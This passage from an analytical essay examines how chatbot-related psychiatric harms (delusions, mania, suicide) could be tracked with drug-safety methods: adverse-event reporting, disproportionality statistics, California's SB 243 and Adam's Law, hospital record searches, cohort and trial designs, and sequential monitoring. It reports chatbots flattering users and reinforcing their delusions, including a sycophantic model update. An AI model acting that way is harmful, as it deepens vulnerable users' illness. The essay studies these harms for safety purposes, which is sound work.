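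Lawsuits probably shaped the selection as well. Of the 45 articles coded for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A complaint gives a journalist names, dates and transcripts, so cases that reach a court are easier to write about. Chung and colleagues think the consistency of the stories points to a credible risk, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because journalists who already know the pattern will look for more cases that fit it.

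Duplicates could also change the result. There were almost exactly two articles for each case, and if chatbot A's 30 reports were duplicated at the same rate, they would describe 15 people. If the other reports contained no duplicates, the proportional ratio would then drop to 1.5 and the odds ratio's interval would run from about 0.9 to 2.6, so there would be no signal.

The review is still useful as a collection of cases. It shows that families have reported delusions, self-harm and deaths after long use of several chatbots, which is enough to justify collecting reports properly. It does not estimate how often these harms occur.

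### Version, dose and time

A chatbot can change overnight while keeping the same name, whereas a tablet of lorlatinib contains the same drug from one year to the next. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the delusions users described on Reddit in spring 2025 had begun weeks earlier, so the late April update that made OpenAI's chatbot more flattering could not fully explain them. A report labeled only "ChatGPT, April" would not have shown whether a delusion began before or after the update.

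Users rarely know which model version they were using. Moore and colleagues could not always identify the model even with full chat logs. The app should therefore attach the model version to each report automatically, along with any company instructions and whether memory was on.

Separating reports by version makes signals harder to detect. If chatbot A's reports came evenly from ten versions, each would have three reports of delusions among 100. The odds ratio for each would still be 3.06, but its confidence interval would run from about 0.95 to 9.8, and none would count as a signal. Analysts could look at the product as a whole first, then compare versions with a method like EBGM that allows for small counts.

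Dose is harder to define. It might mean hours a day, messages sent, months of use or the length of one conversation, and each could matter for a different harm. Six hours of chatting in one night may matter most for mania, because the user loses sleep, while months of daily chats may matter more for dependence. The news articles rarely gave these details. The length of use was unknown in 32 of them and the intensity of use in 31.

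Heavy use just before a crisis may also be a symptom of the illness, because someone who becomes manic sleeps less and writes more. Reports should record how much the person used the chatbot in the months before anyone noticed a change, as well as in the week before the crisis.

Timing is similarly hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues measured the time from the first day of treatment to the adverse event. Among the news articles, 20 reported that the outcome came within 48 hours of chatbot use. This is weak evidence of harm if the person used a chatbot every day, because they would have used it within 48 hours of any event. The date of first use, or of a sudden increase in use, is more informative.

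### Who notices, and what they call it

Physicians sent about half of the reports on lorlatinib. They knew what they had prescribed, and they saw their patients again. Nobody prescribes ChatGPT, and a psychiatrist who admits a patient with delusions may never ask whether the patient used it.

Users are unreliable reporters of some harms. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users who had apparently adopted a false belief still tended to rate the conversation favourably. Someone who thinks a chatbot has revealed their divine mission will not complain about it, and harms that end in the user's death can only be reported by others. Relatives and clinicians therefore also need a way to report, one that doesn't require the user's password. Dai and colleagues include users' loved ones among the people who might report.

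Relatives may notice a change in a user's behaviour that the user misses, but they may not have access to the chat. A good reporting form would let several people add to one case, which would also reduce duplicate reports. Hospitals could ask about chatbot use in admission interviews, but asking only patients who already blamed a chatbot would make the link between chatbot use and harm look stronger than it is.

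MedDRA has terms for delusions, mania and suicide attempts, but "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. *Digital Adverse Events* criticises the label "AI-induced psychosis" for being too narrow and implying a cause that the evidence does not support. It proposes classifying each event by the kind of experience, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and features of the system. Four of these are sensible to record, but requiring a presumed mechanism is risky because coders would have to guess the cause, such as reinforcement of a delusion, before anyone has investigated it.

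Coders should also code the chatbot's behaviour separately from the user's health. "It told my husband he was chosen" describes a possible failure by the chatbot, while "My husband stopped sleeping and was admitted to hospital" describes an adverse event. A report may contain either or both, and a single code for both would make it impossible to study how often one occurs without the other.

Chatbot reports have a major advantage over drug reports because a chat log records every reply, while there is no comparable record of what a drug did in the body. If the user agrees to share the log, clinicians can check what the chatbot wrote, and evaluators can replay the conversation with the current model. One good log can therefore be enough to identify a failure that the developer should fix immediately, before there are enough reports for statistical analysis.

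### When one chatbot dominates

Drug databases cover thousands of products, so one drug rarely affects the overall average much. The chatbot market is far more concentrated. Of the 71 news articles, 51 involved ChatGPT and ten involved Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters.

Suppose chatbot A accounts for 9,000 of 10,000 reports. As before, 3% of its reports concern delusions, compared with 1% for all others.

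| | Delusion | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 270 | 8,730 | 9,000 |
| All other chatbots | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The proportional ratio is still 3.0. But the expected count is now 9,000 × 280/10,000, or 252, because chatbot A's own reports make up most of the average. The ratio of observed to expected reports is only 1.07, and the information component falls from 1.3 to 0.1, with a lower limit below zero. If a product has 90% of all reports, its information component cannot exceed log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, however dangerous the product is. EBGM uses the same expected count and has the same problem.

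A milder version appears in the lorlatinib data. The odds ratio for carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve problem in the wrist, was 64, but the ratio of observed to expected reports was 28. These figures imply that lorlatinib accounted for eight of about 14 such reports in the comparison, so its own reports had raised the expected count.

The odds ratio avoids this problem because it compares chatbot A only with the others. In the second table its lower limit is 1.6, so it still gives a signal. But the comparison now depends on ten reports about products that may attract quite different people. Character.AI appeared only in articles about minors, so comparing it with ChatGPT partly compares teenagers with adults.

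Analysts could compare reports within age groups, or compare one version of ChatGPT with the next. Comparing versions keeps the users more alike, but publicity can still distort the results if a lawsuit about the old version makes people more willing to report problems with the new one. Analysts could also include other products, such as social media and search engines, which would help detect harms that all chatbots share and that comparisons among chatbots cannot reveal.

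### Proposals for collecting reports

Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people report bad experiences with a particular AI system and an administrator looks for patterns and acts on them. They know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases mostly collect news events about AI systems in general, so they contain little information about how one model behaves.

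Dai and colleagues treat the flattering GPT-4o update as a case where informal reporting worked. Complaints spread on Twitter, where likes and reposts showed that many users had the same problem, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Accounts of "spiritual delusions" appeared on Reddit at about the same time but did not bring as decisive a response. Dai and colleagues grant that delusions are harder to fix, but suspect that the pattern was also harder to see in separate personal stories. The flattery affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. Harm to a small group rarely gets shared in this way, so detecting it depends more on someone adding up the reports.

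The best precedent Dai and colleagues give for finding a vulnerable group comes from the US vaccine reporting system. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Only later analysis of the reports showed that the raised risk was confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner. A chatbot database could similarly reveal a raised risk among people with a history of psychosis or bipolar disorder, provided the reporting form asks about that history.

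Either the chatbot's company or an outside body could run the reporting system. The company knows the model version and can change the model, but it may ignore what it finds. An outside body can apply pressure through the media or the courts, but it knows little beyond what the reports contain. It would be sensible for an independent body to receive and publish the reports and for the company to add the technical details to each one.

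*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Governor Gavin Newsom, recommends a government-run system for reporting AI harms in general, not just psychiatric ones. Developers would have to report harms, users could choose to, and the agency would share reports with regulators who know the subject. The report advises starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports among trivial ones.

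For chatbots, that set could be death, serious self-harm, violence and admission to a psychiatric hospital. These events are comparatively easy to define and require no theory of how the chatbot contributed. The set would miss most cases of dependence and many delusions that don't lead to hospital admission, so the agency would need to widen it later, as Bommasani and colleagues expect.

They also suggest that a developer who does enough testing before release, and publishes a summary, could be exempt from mandatory reporting. That would be a mistake for harms to rare users, because these are the harms that testing before release is least able to find. A clean result from 60 simulated high-risk conversations is no reason to stop collecting reports from millions of real conversations.

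Making reporting mandatory will not by itself produce complete reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is required, as with reactions to vaccines. In aviation, reports are kept confidential and people who file them receive limited immunity from penalties, which encourages reporting. Chatbot companies facing lawsuits have a reason not to document more harm, so a reporting law may need similar protection for companies that report promptly. That protection should not prevent injured users from suing.

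### What the law requires

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, is narrower than any of these proposals. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship (State of California, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, 2025). From 1 July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

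The number of referrals, like a count of Claude's crisis banners, is a poor measure of harm. It rises whenever a chatbot gains users or its detector becomes more sensitive. A company whose detector misses everyone would report zero referrals. The law doesn't require operators to report deaths, injuries or the number of users, and the count leaves out psychosis and mania.

An earlier version of the law would have been more useful. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second figure would have come close to counting one kind of chatbot failure. The final law still requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts using evidence-based methods, but it doesn't require them to report the results.

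A second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, goes further for children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It requires operators that admit children to give the public a way to report incidents involving a risk to a child's safety, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). This duty also begins on 1 July 2027.

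The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* says the Attorney General oversees the reporting mechanism. However, the clause that creates it has people report directly to the operator, and doesn't require the operator to count the reports, publish them or pass them on. If each company keeps its reports to itself, nobody can build the two-by-two table, because the reports about other chatbots will be missing.

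Adam's Law could also help investigators. It requires an operator that knows a child has died or seriously harmed themselves "based on the child user's conversations" to keep the relevant records for at least three years. The quoted phrase could mean either that the conversations led to the harm or that the operator learned of the harm from them. On the first reading, a company could argue that it never knew the cause. On the second, it might have no duty to keep the records when a parent reports the death, because the child's conversations could not have revealed it. Drug safety systems avoid both problems by acting on suspicion.

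Neither law creates a way to report incidents involving adults, such as the Soelberg case, although about half the articles in the news review concerned adults.

The FDA requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. This requirement could apply to a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, but it normally doesn't cover a general assistant that people use for support. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* that an FDA advisory committee is considering how to oversee mental-health tools that use generative AI.

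Even the developers of mental health chatbots do not routinely collect reports of harm. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of these chatbots and found little systematic monitoring of adverse events. Researchers in these studies knew who was using the chatbot and could contact them, which makes monitoring far easier than it is among the public. Ethics boards and funders could require such monitoring without a new law. These studies would also supply the number of people who used the chatbot and came to no harm, which no reporting database has.

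## Testing whether the chatbot caused the harm

Some of the people who become ill or die after using a chatbot would have done so anyway. The background rate is how often an event would occur among users if the chatbot had no effect. Without this rate, nobody can tell how many of the reported cases are extra.

### Deaths to expect without any effect

The world suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, the latest year with data, according to UN News (2025). ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If they died by suicide at the world rate, and the chatbot had no effect on anyone,

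1,200,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 ≈ 107,000

of them would die by suicide each year, or about 2,050 each week. Most would have used ChatGPT within days of their death, and some would have written to it about dying. A hundred well-documented deaths after long conversations are therefore compatible with a chatbot that caused all of them, some of them or none. A log may be strong evidence about one death, but it reveals little about the total.

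Suppose ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%. Another 1,070 people would die each year, or about 20 a week. The weekly total varies by about 90 either way through chance alone, so no single week would look unusual. Researchers could detect the excess over a year, but only if they knew the background rate to within a fraction of 1%.

WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* reports that only 86 of 183 countries have death records good enough to use directly. WHO uses models to estimate suicides in the other 97, which account for about 61% of the world's total. Officials also record many suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. Suicide rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, so the right background rate for ChatGPT's users depends on where they live and how old they are.

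Even an exact total of suicides among users could mislead. If conversations with a chatbot led 1,500 people to suicide in a year and prevented 2,000 other suicides, the users' suicide rate would fall even though the chatbot had caused 1,500 deaths.

Psychiatrists' impressions are also an unreliable guide to small changes. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of patients after reading about "AI psychosis", but it never came. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center did notice more patients with AI-related delusions. At a clinic that sees 300 people with new psychosis a year, a 5% rise would add 15 patients, which is less than the usual variation from year to year. Torous's experience is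 therefore evidence against a large wave, but not against a 5% rise.

### Two searches of hospital records

Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for signs that chatbots had made the patients worse. The records contained more than 10 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025. The group found "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of 20 variant spellings in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six were suicidal or harming themselves, and five had eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

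The 38 patients are 0.07% of the 54,000, but this figure is not an incidence, the rate at which new cases arise among people at risk. Nobody routinely asked the patients about chatbots, so the notes mention chatbots only when someone happened to bring them up. The search would have missed a note that named only Gemini. The researchers also did not know how many patients used a chatbot. If 10,000 did, the 38 would be 0.38% of users.

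Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". Clinicians must often fail to record worrying chatbot use, so there is probably much more of it than these cases. But the number of cases may not underestimate the harm that chatbots caused, because some of the 38 patients might have deteriorated anyway. The number of notes about chatbot use rose over time, though Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff.

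The Vanderbilt clinicians' impression led to a similar search. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, started from 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. Among those with a psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. The same was true of 3 of 17 psychotic patients (18%) who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes, and 8 of another 28 (29%) whose delusions involved AI but who had no recorded chatbot use.

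With so few patients, the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. People can also have been mentally unwell before a first psychotic episode. Sixteen of the 28 had already been in a psychiatric hospital, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

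The study suggests that people early in a psychotic illness are the group to monitor, but it doesn't show that chatbots cause first episodes. To test that, researchers would have to compare chatbot use in people with and without a first episode. Clinicians may also look harder for a trigger when a psychosis is new, which would make them more likely to record a troubling chat.

Bergson and colleagues note that their 28 patients, 0.013% of everyone treated, are in line with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The agreement means little, because their figure covers patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures cover users in a single week and individual messages.

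Timing is only slightly more informative. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release made up 57% of the study period, so an even spread over time would have put 16 cases there. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and more clinicians had heard of AI psychosis.

### When the illness comes first

Early illness can lead people to use chatbots heavily, so heavy use and illness could be associated even if chatbots made no one ill. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just beginning find it confusing and are "hungry for answers". Such people looked for answers before chatbots existed, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often type questions about their delusions into search engines.

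*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose psychosis began before his heavy chatbot use. He believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. A researcher who knew only that he was psychotic and used a chatbot heavily might have counted his psychosis as a harm caused by the chatbot.

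Even when the illness came first, the chatbot's replies may still make the person more ill, as in the loops that Weilnhammer and colleagues describe. Researchers need to find out whether the illness would have been milder or shorter without the chatbot.

Other factors can cause both the illness and the chatbot use, or occur alongside them. Age is one such factor, as 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, use AI for mental health advice, according to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*. Drugs are another. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. *Playing with the dials of belief* mentions insomnia, isolation and prescribed stimulants in other reported cases.

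### Comparing users with other people

A cohort study follows people who differ in exposure and compares what happens to them. Researchers might follow 100,000 heavy and 100,000 light chatbot users for a year and count hospital admissions for mania. The main source of bias is that the two groups also differ in other ways. Suppose 5% of the heavy users but only 1.5% of the light users have bipolar disorder, and that each year 1% of people with the disorder are admitted, compared with 0.01% of everyone else. The heavy users will have about 60 admissions and the light users about 25, a ratio of 2.4, even if chatbots have no effect.

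Researchers can remove this difference by comparing people with the same diagnosis, but only if the diagnosis is on record. Suling and Pigeot point out that insurance and health records usually lack information on habits such as smoking and drinking. They also lack information on chatbot use, because chatbots are not prescribed.

Cohorts are also inefficient for rare outcomes, since there would be only about nine suicides a year among 100,000 people. A case-control study starts with the outcome and looks back. Researchers could take 500 people with a first psychotic episode and 500 similar people without one, and ask both groups how much they used chatbots before the patients' first symptoms.

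The main problem here is memory. Patients and their families have been searching for an explanation and may have read about AI psychosis, so they may be more likely than healthy people to recall and report heavy chatbot use. Suppose 150 of the 500 people in each group were heavy users, but a third of those in the healthy group don't mention it. The researchers record 150 heavy users among the patients and 100 in the healthy group, and the odds ratio is (150/350)/(100/400), or about 1.7, when it should be 1. Account data would avoid this error if both groups agreed to share it.

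### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled case series compares each person with themselves. Researchers study only people who had the event and check whether it happened more often in exposed periods than in unexposed ones. Genes, sex and childhood stay the same throughout, so they can't distort the result.

Suppose 200 people were admitted with mania during one year, and each had four weeks of very heavy chatbot use that year. If 40 of the admissions fell in those weeks and 160 in the other 48, the rates are 10 and 3.3 a week, a ratio of 3. The main problem is that the mania may have caused the heavy use. If mania began before the heavy use in 30 of the 40 cases, only 10 remain, or 2.5 a week, and the apparent harm disappears. Researchers would have to date each episode from the first nights of lost sleep instead of the admission. Comparing people's heavy-use weeks with their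 own other weeks works badly for suicide, because there are no later weeks to compare.

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a change of model, because a company's release date does not depend on any one user's health. For example, they could compare psychiatric admissions among ChatGPT users in the months before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. The flattering update of April 2025 would be harder to study because OpenAI began to withdraw it after four days.

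The main bias comes from anything else that changed at the same time. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how American researchers tested their vaccine monitoring system on two whooping cough vaccines. The older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, which contradicted the earlier trials. Recorded seizures had been rising over the years, most likely because hospitals had become better at collecting data. The number of psychiatric notes that mention chatbots is rising in the same way.

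A comparison group helps show whether a model change caused the harm. If admissions rose by 8% among ChatGPT users after the change and by 6% among users of a chatbot that had not changed, only the extra two percentage points could be due to the new model.

### What a randomised trial would need

Random assignment rules out reverse causation and systematic differences between groups, because chance decides who gets which version of the chatbot. A trial could give one group a current chatbot and the other a more cautious version, then compare the groups' sleep, suicidal thoughts and hospital admissions.

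The difficulty is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. If an event normally affects 1 in 1,000 people a year and the chatbot doubles that, each group needs about 23,500. Detecting a 1% rise in suicide over a year would take about 1.8 billion people in each group, more than ChatGPT's weekly users.

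Trials have biases too. People assigned to the cautious version can open another chatbot, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of any harm. Careful researchers would also exclude people in crisis. Two disputes over drugs show how much trials can reveal despite these limits.

### Antidepressants in young people

Doctors had long suspected that antidepressants made some patients suicidal. Depression itself can also make people suicidal, so individual cases could not show whether the drugs were responsible. There were plausible explanations of how the drugs might have this effect, but FDA (2006) warned that proposing a mechanism is quite different from demonstrating a causal link.

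The FDA pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants in children and adolescents. The trials had 4,582 participants, with 109 suicide-related events in 23 manufacturers' trials and 11 in one publicly funded trial, according to MDedge's *Antidepressants Raise Suicide Risk, Data Show*. They averaged five events each, so a four-to-one split between drug and placebo in any one of them could easily be luck. In the pooled data, about 4% of patients on the drugs and 2% on placebo had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* reports. Because patients were assigned to the drug or placebo at random, the difference was good evidence that the drugs caused the harm. The FDA called it the "first systematic demonstration of a causal link".

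Nobody in these trials died by suicide, so the trials did not show that the drugs increased deaths. Antidepressant trials had also typically excluded suicidal patients. Another analysis put the rates closer together, at 3% and 2%. The finding was still firm enough for the FDA to require a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

Chatbot researchers could copy the method by running many small trials and asking participants in each the same questions about suicidal thoughts, sleep and certainty in a belief. They would have to agree on the questions beforehand, because results measured in different ways are hard to pool.

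### Varenicline

The FDA approved varenicline, a pill that helps people stop smoking, in May 2006. Accounts of suicidal behaviour in people taking it soon appeared in the press, on internet sites, in case reports and in the FDA's own reporting system, according to *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline* (Davies and Thomas, 2016). The FDA gave it a boxed warning in 2009. Giving up smoking can itself cause low mood and irritability, so it was impossible to tell from the reports whether these symptoms came from quitting or from the pill.

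The FDA required the manufacturers to run a trial called EAGLES, which randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, another drug called bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. The researchers deliberately included people with psychiatric disorders, the group in which harm seemed most likely. *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES* describes 12 weeks of treatment and 12 of follow-up at 140 centres in 16 countries. Suicide alone would have been too rare to study, so the main measure combined 16 kinds of psychiatric harm.

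*Tobacco use disorder in patients with other mental disorders* reports that neither drug significantly increased these harms in people with or without a psychiatric disorder. In December 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning from varenicline (Perrone, 2016, *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban*). The reports of harm had justified a study, but it did not confirm them. The mistaken alarm also did harm, because varenicline helped more people quit than the patch or bupropion did.

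The trial did not prove that varenicline is harmless. Beard, Jackson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* that a result like this can mean either that there is no effect or that the data were too weak to show one. The FDA (2016) concluded that the risk was lower than it had suspected but still present, especially in people being treated for mental illness. Psychiatric patients needed a stable diagnosis to join, so the trial provides little evidence about people in an acute crisis.

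The definition of harm can also change the result. EAGLES counted mainly moderate and severe events and found no significant increase with bupropion. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a review that took over 95% of its psychiatric data from the same trial, counted events of any severity and concluded that bupropion increases them. A chatbot trial could find more sleepless nights but no more hospital admissions, so researchers should decide in advance which of these they are testing.

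More than seven years passed between the boxed warning and its removal. A trial of that length would be useless for deciding whether to withdraw a chatbot version that its maker replaces within months. It could still test a feature that lasts across versions, such as memory or the way a chatbot responds to delusions.

### Checking the numbers every month

A regulator would want to spot harm before a long study ends, but each extra test of the data adds another chance of a false alarm. If an analyst runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate ten times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%.

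The FDA often uses a method called MaxSPRT, short for maximum sequential probability ratio testing, which sets a stricter boundary before monitoring begins. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain how it works. At each look, the analyst compares the total number of events so far, *O*, with the number expected from the background rate, *E*. If *O* is larger, the score is

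*O* ln(*O*/*E*) − (*O* − *E*),

which measures how much better a raised rate fits the data than the background rate does. Otherwise the score is zero. To find the boundary, the analyst simulates many monitoring periods in which the product has no effect, notes the highest score in each, and takes the value that only 5% of them exceed.

Suppose researchers expect ten admissions for psychosis a month among people using a new chatbot version, and plan to check the data once a month for 12 months. The boundary is then about 2.7. The observed numbers below are invented.

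| Month | Expected so far | Observed so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 30 | 42 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 40 | 57 | 3.2 |

An ordinary test would have flagged the chatbot in the first month, since 16 or more admissions would occur by chance just under 5% of the time. MaxSPRT flags it in the fourth month. If the chatbot is harmful, the delay exposes users to the harm for three more months.

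The boundary accounts only for chance, and bias may be the bigger problem. Schuemie and colleagues tested the method on records of the 2009 swine flu vaccine, using outcomes that the vaccine was not thought to cause, such as a bruised toe, so any alarm was presumably false. The target false-alarm rate was 5% over nine monthly looks.

| False alarms | Ordinary repeated tests | MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|
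| Compared with the previous year's background rate | 28.0% | 18.3% |
| Compared with the same people at other times | 4.3% | 2.2% |

MaxSPRT lowered the first figure, but comparing people with themselves helped far more. When Schuemie and colleagues also used the harmless outcomes to measure and correct the bias, the 18.3% fell to 5.4%. Chatbot researchers could do the same with appendicitis or broken wrists. If heavy users seem to have more appendicitis, the comparison is flawed, and any excess of psychosis in the same data is suspect.

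*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains that sequential tests also assume earlier data will not change. But a coroner may take months to rule a death a suicide, which would change a total the analyst had already tested. New chatbot versions also restart the count, often before enough events have occurred to reach the boundary.

This kind of monitoring is uncommon even for AI sold as a medical product. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

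### Linking chats to health records

Most of these designs require a person's chat transcripts, which companies hold, and records of what happened to the person afterwards, which hospitals hold. Morrin proposes that clinicians file short reports of suspected chatbot-related episodes, invite the patients to donate their transcripts, and link these to later admissions, detentions under mental health law, medication changes and self-harm. Researchers could then see whether lost sleep or odd beliefs appeared before the chats intensified, and whether patients who received worse replies had worse outcomes.

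UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a similar plan with Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records.

Morrin expects linkage to replace anecdotes with denominators and effect sizes. That requires patients who stayed stable and people who are well to donate transcripts too, just as any case-control study needs controls.

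The small number of known cases is another obstacle. Vanderbilt found 28 in over three years. If half of such patients donated their chat logs, researchers would need about 36 hospitals of that size to collect 500 logs in the same time. Asking every psychiatric patient about chatbots would probably turn up more cases, but some patients will have deleted their chats, and others will refuse to share them or will have died.

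Morrin names consent, data protection and clinical responsibility as the main governance problems. Clinical responsibility is easy to overlook, but if a researcher opens a donated log and finds a suicide plan from the previous night, someone has to be on duty to act on it. A study that reads logs only months later avoids promising a rescue it can't provide, but it must make clear to donors that nobody is monitoring their chats as they happen. To protect privacy, Morrin recommends removing identifying details, storing names separately and keeping the data in secure research environments with strict access controls.

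Some studies could avoid reading chats. Companies already run experiments that give different users different model versions. If users agreed to take part, a company could share only which version each person received, and an independent body could link that to hospital admissions. Because the company assigned versions at random, a difference in admissions would be evidence that the model version caused it. For a harm that normally affects 1 in 1,000 people a year, about 47,000 volunteers would be enough to detect a doubling.
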